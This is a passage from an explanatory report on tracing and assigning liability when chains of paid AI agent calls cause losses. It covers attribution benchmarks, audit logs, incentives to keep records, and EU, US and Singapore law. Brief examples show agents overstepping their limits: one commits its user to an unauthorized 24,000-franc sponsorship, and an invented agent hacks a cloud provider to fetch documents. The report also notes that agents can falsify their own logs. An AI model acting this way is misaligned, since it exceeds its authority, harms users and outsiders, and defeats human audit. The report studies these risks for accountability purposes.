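*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how well records show who was responsible for an action. Every action has a responsibility chain, which runs from whoever carried it out back to the person who started the job. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the records give the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties the records identify, counting back from the one that acted and stopping at the first gap.

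Suppose each seller in the example logs only its immediate buyer, with nothing to connect one purchase to another, and the user knows which agent is theirs.

| Action | Full chain | Parties recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the report | Report agent, user's agent, user | 3 of 3 |
| Looking up the registry | Records agent, report agent, user's agent, user | 2 of 4 |
| Writing the summary | Summarising agent, report agent, user's agent, user | 2 of 4 |
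| Running the model | Model provider, summarising agent, report agent, user's agent, user | 2 of 5 |

Completeness is 25% and depth is 2.25. Depth isn't adjusted for chain length, so it has to be compared with the average length of the full chains, which is 4 here. If every seller also logged which earlier call its work was for, and an investigator could see all the logs, both measures would reach their maximum.

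Neither measure deals with tampering, so Nian and colleagues grade that separately. At the lowest level, anyone with access can edit the log unnoticed. The higher levels are logs that only allow additions, then logs in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before (so that altering an entry breaks the links after it), and then signed logs that outsiders can verify. Signing an old log doesn't help much, because someone may already have changed it.

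Good records needn't slow agents down. A tool from the same research group intercepts each action and signs a record of it, which adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while an x402 payment takes about a second to settle. The tool identifies the agent that acted but only part of the chain above that agent. Nian and colleagues list combining partial records from several firms as an open problem, and they have not yet fully audited a single system.

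### Finding the agent and the step

Even with every seller's logs, someone has to find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each failure, three experts marked the agent and the step responsible, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers.

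The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It was best at identifying the agent when it read the whole log at once, and got the agent right 53.5% of the time. Reading one step at a time worked best for finding the step, but GPT-4o still found the right one only 14.2% of the time, compared with an average of 11.6% for random guesses. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, it hardly ever found the right step.

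Newer results are much better, though the table combines different tests and isn't a ranking.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best 2025 methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Who&When short runs, Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Who&When long runs, Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |
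| Who&When long runs, BLADE | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Planted errors in one system, BLADE | 84.0% | 80.9% |

The Claude results come from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Their percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long runs, so a single run would change the score by almost 4 points. They also found that small models' internal activity contains more information about failures than their answers do. When asked directly, one Qwen model found the step in at most 14.3% of short runs, but a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity found it in 47.6%.

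*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures with full records of each agent's instructions, inputs and outputs. Being able to also rerun the system from a suspected step raised accuracy at identifying the failing step slightly further, to 33.3%. A marketplace buyer usually has less information than even a record of every agent's outputs would provide, because it sees only the final seller's output.

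*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tries to separate agents that introduce an error from agents that pass one on. It estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, checks whether the agent used those sources faithfully, and then considers the whole run before naming the decisive step. In the example, it would distinguish a report agent that misread a correct registry entry from one that accurately repeated an outdated entry. Diagnosing 1,228 failed runs cost about $1.90, or 0.15 cents each, so diagnosis would be affordable even for a forty-cent report.

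BLADE scores highest on Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast (2026)*, the makers of Who&When Pro inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This makes the cause of each failure certain, but a planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. BLADE's step accuracy was 80.9% on planted failures and 31.0% on natural failures of the same system.

Accuracy at naming the agent can also overstate how well a model locates the failure. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of long runs but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used training to improve a small model until it beat the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14 points at naming the agent on TraceElephant.

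A near miss is often good enough for a developer fixing a single system, but in a chain of paid calls, being off by a step or two may mean blaming the wrong firm. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable (2026)*, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of long programming runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. If a marketplace confiscated deposits based only on Claude Opus 5's diagnosis, it would punish the wrong agent in about 18% of long runs and a third of short ones. Such a diagnosis is useful for deciding whom to investigate, but too weak to settle a claim.

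### When no single call failed

All of these tests assume that one step was to blame. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures of customer-service agents and could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of them (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing the job. The usual practice is to label the point where it stopped, so always choosing the last step, without reading anything, was correct 67% to 96% of the time on their data. Some published methods do clearly better than such rules on other data.

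The forty-cent report could fail in the same way. If the supplier's trouble appeared only in court records, and the report agent never searched them, every call it paid for may have returned a correct answer.

The choice of definition can also change which agent is to blame. Suppose the records agent sends outdated entries and the report agent, whose job includes checking them, doesn't notice. Under the Who&When definition, the records agent is responsible because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the report agent, because the error was still recoverable until the report agent missed it.

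Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, avoid having to choose one culprit. They define a party's contribution to a harm as

*P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, had the party's decisions been neutral)*

If outdated entries raised the chance of the loss from 10% to 90%, the records agent's contribution is 80 percentage points. But if a careless summary would have misled the user just as badly on its own, correcting either fault alone leaves the chance at 90%, and the formula gives both agents a contribution of zero. An investigator would have to consider the two faults together. Hu and colleagues also want records of what each party could have known beforehand, which matters for a records agent that saw only a five-cent query.

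### What a useful record contains

Logs kept by the agent under investigation are weak evidence, because a faulty or compromised agent can omit or invent entries and the firm running it can rewrite the log (Figuera 2026, *Notarized Agents*). In Figuera's design, the service that receives a call signs a receipt giving the time, the type of action, whether it succeeded, and fingerprints of the request and the answer. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the calling agent's owner can read it, then adds it to a public log.

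A simpler option is the signed receipt described in x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts*. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols (2026)* describes a shopping protocol that goes further. It uses signed mandates for the checkout and the payment, and the payment processor sends its receipt to every party that needs evidence.

For a chain of calls, the records would have to include at least the following:

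| Record | What it would settle in the example |
|---|---|
| Signed request and answer | Whether the records agent sent a wrong entry or the report agent misread a right one |
| Versions of the model, instructions and data | Whether the summarising agent used the promised model, and how old the registry copy was |
| Identifier of the parent call | Which of the day's lookups went into this report |
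| Owner at the time of the call | Whom to pursue if the agent's identity has since changed hands |

A fingerprint proves that a text is the original but can't recreate a missing one, so someone has to store the requests and answers for as long as a loss may take to appear. A few days might be enough for a share price, while a report on a supplier could need a year or more.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance (2026)* extends the chain back to the event that prompted a data request and the authority to pay for it, and forward to the decision that followed. In the example, the user would have to show that the report led to the $20,000 payment, since a user who had already decided to pay lost nothing because of the error.

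### Storage, secrets and missing logs

Storing call records is cheap if they stay off the blockchain. If a call produces a 100-kilobyte record and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping the record for a year costs about 0.0024 cents, roughly a thousandth of the price of the two-cent model call. Writing an entry to the blockchain at $0.0027, the median fee for a rating on Base, would cost 13.5% of that price. *TessIndex (2026)* proposes keeping the records in an ordinary database and putting only anchors on the blockchain to expose later changes. If one anchor covered 1,000 records, each record's share of the fee would be about 0.0003 cents.

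Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A seller's instructions and choice of suppliers may be most of what sets it apart from its rivals, but they are also very useful for diagnosis. When Chen and colleagues removed only the agents' inputs from the records, step accuracy fell from 30% to 19%. A seller could keep its records private, publish their fingerprints at the time of the call, and show the originals only to an investigator in a dispute.

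Personal data raises a similar problem, because registry entries name directors and requests can reveal whom the user plans to deal with. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with privacy rules that require firms to keep as little personal data as possible. They suggest redacting records and restricting access, but have not established how much can be hidden before an audit stops working. Personal data should in any case stay off a public blockchain, where nobody can delete it.

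If a seller keeps no logs, the text may still hold some evidence. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. In tests with four to six agents, an auditor with the keys matched 82% to 87% of the words and word fragments in the final text to the agent that wrote them. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, the reported agent-level attribution was only 21% to 24%. The method also requires every agent to add the signal as it writes, which a seller that won't keep logs is unlikely to accept.

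### Who has a reason to keep the evidence?

Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem with testing how agents behave in combination. The whole marketplace benefits from these tests, but the firm that runs them pays for them, so each firm does best by running none.

A marketplace can change this through its treatment of missing records. Suppose a seller is at fault in a share *x* of its disputes. If it keeps reliable records, it loses that share. If it keeps none, the marketplace rules against it in a share *s* of disputes. Leaving aside the cost of storage, keeping records pays if

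*x < s*

If a marketplace clears every seller whose fault nobody can prove (*s* = 0), no seller gains by keeping records. If it always rules against sellers without records (*s* = 1), all but the very worst sellers gain by keeping them. If *s* is one third, a seller at fault in 10% of disputes will keep records and one at fault in 60% won't, so a lack of records is a warning to buyers. A strict rule would be hard on a small seller that lost its logs by accident, and courts have their own rules about missing evidence.

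The seller must also commit to its records before it knows how the job turned out. Otherwise it can wait for a complaint, produce the records that clear it and claim to have lost the rest. Publishing a fingerprint of each record at the time of the call prevents this, because the marketplace then knows that the record existed.

The buyer and seller also have opposite interests, so it is useful for both to keep a signed copy of the answer. The report agent will want to produce the records agent's signed answer if the registry entries were wrong, and the records agent will want to produce it if the entries were right and the report agent misread them. This protection fails when one owner secretly controls both agents, since the owner can then delete both copies.

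## Who should pay when a chain of calls causes harm?

Complete records would show which call failed, but not who should bear the loss. In the forty-cent example, the $20,000 loss is a million times the price of the two-cent model call and 80,000 times what the report agent keeps from the sale. The supplier that took the money is the obvious party to repay it, but suppose that supplier has disappeared.

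### Prevention and ability to pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should aim to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions. One way is to put each loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, even if that party did nothing wrong. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would arrange the cheapest precaution themselves, whatever the legal rule. But negotiating over a $20,000 risk would cost more than a two-cent sale is worth, so the legal rule affects whether the parties take that precaution.

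In the earlier calculation, a second registry lookup cost 5 cents and saved the user about $72 on average. The report agent is best placed to buy it. But the user can also take cheap precautions, such as placing a small trial order, and only the user knows how much is at stake. Under Calabresi's test, either of them could therefore be responsible for the loss, depending on the error and on what the user disclosed.

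Steven Shavell added a second consideration in 1986, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. A party that can't pay for all the harm it causes will treat its own assets as the most it can lose, and will take too little care. If a precaution costs *c* and lowers the chance of having to pay by *δ*, a seller with assets *A* will take it only if

*δ × A > c*

The second lookup lowers the chance of the $20,000 loss by about 0.36 percentage points. The table shows the assets a fully liable report agent would need before it had reason to take each precaution.

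| Precaution | Cost per report | Assets needed |
|---|---|---|
| Second registry lookup | $0.05 | $14 |
| The same lookup, if only one victim in ten wins compensation | $0.05 | $138 |
| Review by a person, with the same benefit | $10 | $2,768 |

Even a very small seller may have enough to lose to take a cheap precaution, but $14 would repay less than a thousandth of the user's loss. If the seller has many faulty reports outstanding, the first claim takes everything it has, so the others cost it nothing.

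An owner can also keep an agent's assets low on purpose. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi operator had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that an injured pedestrian could not sue the operator personally on the basis of this structure alone. An owner of AI agents could likewise form a separate company for each agent.

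### Leaving the loss with the buyer

The buyer agent's owner decides what the agent may do, benefits from its work and knows what depends on the answer. If the owner bears the loss, calls stay cheap and the owner has good reason not to risk $20,000 on a $0.40 report.

Many buyers might prefer that arrangement. At the earlier error rates, wrong reports cost this user $386 on average, so a report agent that covered the full risk would have to add about that much to its price. If it couldn't tell its customers apart, and had 99 users with $20 at stake for every one with $20,000, it would have to charge each an extra $4.24. The small users' expected loss is only 39 cents, so they would go to a rival that offered no cover.

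The main objection to making the buyer pay is that the buyer can't see the rest of the chain. If the buyer bears every loss, the report agent gains nothing from a second lookup unless buyers can recognise a better report. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against making a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who has no real control but is there to absorb the blame.

The case for holding an owner responsible is stronger when the owner's own agent misleads an outsider. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to an unauthorized sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The people who dealt with the agent couldn't see his instructions, but he could have limited what it was able to promise.

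### One party answers for the chain

Tomašev and colleagues propose firebreaks, points at which an agent must either accept liability or stop to ask for new authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as financial trades. An orchestrator that accepts liability at a firebreak in effect insures the user against harm caused by the sellers it hires.

This rule fits Calabresi's test well. The report agent chose the records agent and the summarising agent, saw their work and could have tested them. The user could claim against a single party without having to find the call that failed. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2026, suggests a milder version, in which a court would presume that the orchestrator's developer is primarily responsible unless the developer proved otherwise.

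The main objection is Shavell's problem. An agent that keeps 25 cents per report can promise to cover $20,000 but probably can't pay it. Tomašev and colleagues note that a signed spending mandate limits what a failed task can cost, but in the example that limit would apply to the forty cents, not to the money the user sent to the supplier.

If the report agent stopped to ask before each five-cent lookup, users would soon approve every request without reading it. Firebreaks therefore make the most sense at the few points where the possible loss suddenly grows. The report agent can't recognise such a point unless the user's agent tells it about the $20,000.

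### Dividing the loss among contributors

Suppose three sellers were at fault. The records agent supplied old entries, the report agent didn't check their dates, and the model provider secretly used a cheaper model that left a warning out of the summary. A court assigns 40% of the fault to the records agent, 50% to the report agent and 10% to the model provider. The records agent's owner has $500, the report agent's owner has $5,000 and the model provider is a large company.

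| Rule | Records agent's owner pays | Report agent's owner pays | Model provider pays | User bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss stays with the buyer | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Orchestrator answers for the chain | $0 | $5,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| Shares by contribution | $500 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $12,500 |
| Joint liability | $500 | $5,000 | $14,500 | $0 |

Under joint liability, the user can claim the whole sum from any contributor, and whoever pays can then claim from the others. This protects the victim best, because the risk that one seller is insolvent falls on the other sellers, who at least had some choice about whom to trade with.

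The burden falls on whoever has money, though. The model provider pays more than seven times its share because it sold one two-cent call in a chain where two other sellers had little money. Large companies would respond by charging more, capping their liability by contract or refusing small customers.

Liability by share avoids this and lets a firm predict its costs from its own conduct. But the user bears every share that a seller can't pay. The rule also requires a court to work out who contributed what, and current methods of tracing failures are bad at this.

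Making each seller pay only a share of the harm can also weaken its incentive to take care. Suppose a seller could spend $1 to cut the expected harm from $4 to $2.50. If it always pays half of the harm, the precaution saves it only 75 cents, so it won't spend the $1. This is the team problem that Holmstrom described. A negligence rule can solve it by letting a careful seller pay nothing. The seller would then rather spend $1 on the precaution than pay an expected $2 for harm.

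For this to work, a court has to know how much care is enough. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, convened a working group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (IMDA, 2026) reports that the group generally agreed that weak safeguards would be careless, but found it hard to say what level was reasonable.

### The operator and the model developer

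The law professor Reinier Kraakman used the word "gatekeeper" in 1986 for a party that can prevent wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate. A marketplace operator fits this description. It can see many buyers' complaints about a seller, require a deposit from the seller, and remove the seller. It is also usually richer than the seller and easier to find.

A marketplace operator that earns $0.001 per payment would need 20 million payments to cover one $20,000 loss. If it were liable for every failed call, it would probably admit only large sellers or drop risky services such as due-diligence reports. Open protocols would also let sellers move to a directory outside the law's reach. A narrower duty would cost the operator much less. It might have to pay only if it couldn't identify the seller, or if it had kept a seller listed after learning of serious failures.

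The model developer can fix a fault once for every chain that uses the model, and it can often afford to pay. But it knows little about how others use the model. Some members of the Singapore group would expect developers to provide only general safeguards and testing, while others argued that developers have the most control and should do more. Whether the developer should pay probably depends on the failure. It makes sense for the developer to pay when its model fails to follow clear instructions, but not when the model accurately summarises registry entries that were already out of date.

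### Compulsory insurance

Insurance addresses Shavell's problem because the money to pay claims is there before any harm occurs. Suppose one in ten million two-cent calls leads to a $20,000 claim. Claims then cost an average of 0.2 cents per call, a tenth of the price. If one call in a million leads to such a claim, the average cost is 2 cents and the price has to double to cover it.

Nobody has good figures for that rate, and it would vary between an image caption and a report on a supplier. An insurer also finds it as hard as a buyer does to judge how careful a seller is. If the premium doesn't depend on care, an insured seller has less reason to be careful. Insurers also prefer independent risks, but these claims may arrive together, because an out-of-date registry copy or a fault in a popular model can make thousands of chains fail on the same day.

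A flat premium would be hardest on small sellers. A $500 annual policy would use up the profit from 2,000 reports sold at forty cents each. Amazon's rule for its shopping site is a possible model because it applies only above a threshold. Since 2021, sellers with more than $10,000 of sales in a month have had to carry at least $1 million of liability cover. But hardly any seller in the Bazaar would have reached that threshold, and a seller with little revenue can still cause a large loss. Some insurers are also becoming less willing to cover the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

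### Strangers who signed nothing

Now suppose the supplier is honest, but the report wrongly describes it as bankrupt and the user cancels the order. The supplier didn't buy the report or agree to any terms, and it may never learn why it lost the business. Unlike a buyer, it couldn't have chosen a better report agent or paid extra for cover. Making third parties bear their own losses is therefore much harder to justify than making buyers do so, and a disclaimer in the buyer's contract generally doesn't bind third parties.

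The US Supreme Court decided a similar case in 1985. The credit-reporting company Dun & Bradstreet had employed a high-school student to read bankruptcy filings. It then wrongly told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders was bankrupt. The filing was from a former employee of the builder. The Court let a jury's award of $350,000 stand, so Dun & Bradstreet was liable for the report regardless of how little it had paid for the information.

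Some harms to strangers are much harder to fit into existing law. The Singapore group considered an invented case in which a woman asks her agent to sign up for a class at midnight. Her documents are unavailable, so the agent hacks the cloud company that stores them and exposes other people's files. Members generally agreed that each party's carelessness could foreseeably harm outsiders, but the company that supplied the agent might not be closely enough connected to those outsiders to owe them a duty of care. The harm might also have happened even though everyone took reasonable care.

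For such cases, the group discussed strict liability, which doesn't require fault. One designated party could compensate the victim first and then reclaim money from the others. Some members feared that this would expose companies to unlimited claims and treat careful developers no better than careless ones. Others replied that companies that deploy unpredictable agents know the risk they are taking. Possible compromises included a cap on liability and a limit on how many steps away a liable party could be. In the forty-cent example, a one-step limit would cover the report agent, and a two-step limit would add the records agent and the summarising agent but not the model provider.

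### European product liability

The EU's new rules are in Directive 2024/2853, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024). Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

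The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. A company that puts its own name on someone else's agent also counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

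None of this helps the user in the example. The directive covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, except for property used only for work and data used for work. It protects people but not companies, and it excludes "pure economic loss", so losing money is not enough by itself. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts these rules with a warning from JPMorgan Chase that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

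Information isn't a product under the directive either. In 2021, under the older rules, the EU's highest court considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. It held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Software that looks up a registry entry is a product, but an outdated entry may be only information, so courts will have to decide which caused the harm.

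The directive matters more when a cheap call leads to physical harm. Suppose a delivery robot buys traffic data for a cent per call and hits a pedestrian because the data is wrong. The directive gives traffic data for a navigation system as an example of a digital service that can count as part of a product. If the robot's manufacturer authorized the connection and the data made the robot defective, the manufacturer and the data seller would be jointly liable. The pedestrian could claim full compensation from either, and no contract could limit the claim.

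A small data seller might still face a ruinous bill. The directive lets a small software company agree with the manufacturer in advance that the manufacturer won't reclaim the money from it, but the software company remains liable to the pedestrian.

An agent that picks its own suppliers complicates this. A manufacturer doesn't consent to a component merely by making a connection technically possible, so the robot's maker could argue that it never approved a data seller the robot found in an open directory. That argument would be weaker if the maker had designed the robot to shop for data. Srinivasan notes more generally that the rules on components assume someone chose the parts beforehand.

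Online platforms have a more limited duty. A platform that lets consumers buy from traders can be liable only if two conditions are met. First, an average consumer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, supplied the product. Second, the platform fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or whoever supplied the product, within a month of the victim's request. A directory of anonymous wallets would often meet the second condition because it couldn't name anyone, but it probably wouldn't meet the first if it plainly presents itself as a catalogue of other people's services.

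In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right opposed them.

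### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they can also argue that others were at fault.

AB 316 doesn't create a claim, so the user would still need one, such as negligence. Under California's general rule, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. In the example, the report agent's owner couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the agent chose the records agent by itself, but the owner could argue that it had no reason to expect outdated entries from a seller with a good track record.

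AB 316 covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so when several companies' agents interact, it seems to bar all of those companies from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan objects that the law doesn't specify which company loses this defence, but the more serious gap is that it doesn't divide the loss between them.

### Contracts between programs

In law, an agent is usually a person or company with authority to act for another. A program can't be an agent in this sense, but its owner can still be bound by what it does. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed it.

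Courts have also refused to treat software as a separate party that can be held responsible for harm. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about fares. The airline had in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this.

A contract made between programs can bind their owners even when the result looks absurd. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case from 2020, a fault at a crypto exchange led one trader's program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The court upheld the trades because the programmer had not known of any mistake when writing the program. One judge disagreed and would have considered whether a reasonable trader would see the trades as an obvious error. IMDA notes that the programs followed fixed rules, so it is unclear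 how the court would treat an AI agent that makes choices its programmer never considered.

The report agent may therefore have a contract with the user, but that doesn't make it liable for $20,000. In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late. The English court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits because the carrier hadn't known the mill would stand idle. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner pointed out in 1989 that this rule gives a customer with a lot at stake a reason to say so, and the seller can then take more care or charge more. A user's agent that sends only the supplier's name has given the report agent no such warning, although the purpose of a due-diligence report is itself a hint that money depends on it.

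Claims outside contract are also difficult when the only loss is money. US courts often allow claims against a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide someone else's transaction, but usually only from people the business meant to guide or knew its customer would pass the information to. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a negligence claim by a lender that relied on an auditor's careless work for another company, reasoning that auditors might otherwise owe unlimited sums to any number of strangers. The records agent could make the same argument about a user it had never heard of.

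### Amazon and its third-party sellers

US courts disagree about whether a marketplace should be liable for its sellers' goods. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a replacement laptop battery exploded and badly burned the buyer. A California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable, as a shop would be, because it had stored and shipped the battery and taken the payment. A year later, in *Loomis v. Amazon*, another California appeals court extended this liability to a case where the seller had shipped the product, a hoverboard, itself.

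The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021). A small child had swallowed a battery from a remote control bought through Amazon. The court held that Amazon was not the seller because it had never owned the remote, even though it had stored and delivered it.

The California rulings would be hard to apply to most agent marketplaces. Coinbase's Bazaar and Binance's directory help a buyer find a service, and the buyer then calls the seller directly. A marketplace that set the terms, handled the money and returned the result under its own name would look more like Amazon. Both cases also concerned physical goods and injuries. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the information in a mushroom guide as a product after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. Section 230 of the Communications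 Decency Act also generally protects US operators from claims that treat them as the publisher of a seller's own description.

### Disclaimers and caps

When there is a written contract, its terms often matter more than these cases. Amazon Web Services began selling access to other companies' AI agents through its marketplace in 2025. Its standard customer agreement, as of 2024, provides third-party content "as is" and caps liability at what the customer paid for the relevant service over the previous 12 months. OpenAI's 2024 consumer terms set the cap at that amount or $100, whichever is greater.

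If the user had bought only the forty-cent report, the first kind of cap would limit the claim to forty cents. The second would allow $100, or 0.5% of the loss. Such caps are reasonable for a company that sells millions of cheap calls and can't see what each one is for. But if every company in the chain has one, the buyer bears nearly the whole loss, whatever the court decides about fault. The Singapore group had the same worry about disclaimers, which some countries limit, as Singapore does in its Unfair Contract Terms Act.

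An x402 purchase may involve no such terms. The buyer signs a payment, and its agent may never open the page where the seller published its conditions. US courts usually enforce online terms only if the customer had notice of them and agreed in some way. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company used software to query a database every day and received the owner's terms with each answer. A federal appeals court held the company to those terms because it knew them and kept using the service. A buyer whose agent makes thousands of calls to the same seller is in a similar position, but a buyer whose agent purchases a single report and sees the terms only afterwards has a good argument that they don't apply.

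### The law applied to the forty-cent report

Suppose that the registry entries were out of date, the report agent failed to notice, and everyone else did their work properly. The user's possible claims look like this:

| Party | Most promising claim | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Fraud | It has disappeared |
| Report agent's owner | Breach of contract, or careless false information | Liability caps, few assets, possibly unknown identity, and no warning that $20,000 was at stake |
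| Records agent's owner | Careless false information | No contract with the user, and no knowledge of the user or the payment |
| Summarising agent's owner and model provider | None | They accurately processed what they received |
| Marketplace operator | Misleading presentation of the service | It described itself as a directory, and the seller wrote the listing |

Among the sellers, the report agent's owner is clearly the best one to sue, and a firebreak would also place the liability there. If that owner loses, it can claim against the records agent's owner under their five-cent contract, but it faces the same obstacles as the user did. The records agent's owner could reply that it never knew about the $20,000 and that its customer should have checked the date. The game in Erlei and Meub's experiment enforced liability perfectly, but here the user would have to identify the owner behind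 a wallet, possibly in another country, and spend thousands of dollars suing someone who may have only a few hundred.

The user will therefore probably bear most of the loss. Its claim would be much stronger if its agent had told the report agent about the $20,000 and the report agent had accepted the job on those terms. The loss would then be foreseeable, and the report agent's owner could hardly deny intending the report to guide the payment. But a sensible report agent would not have accepted that risk for forty cents.
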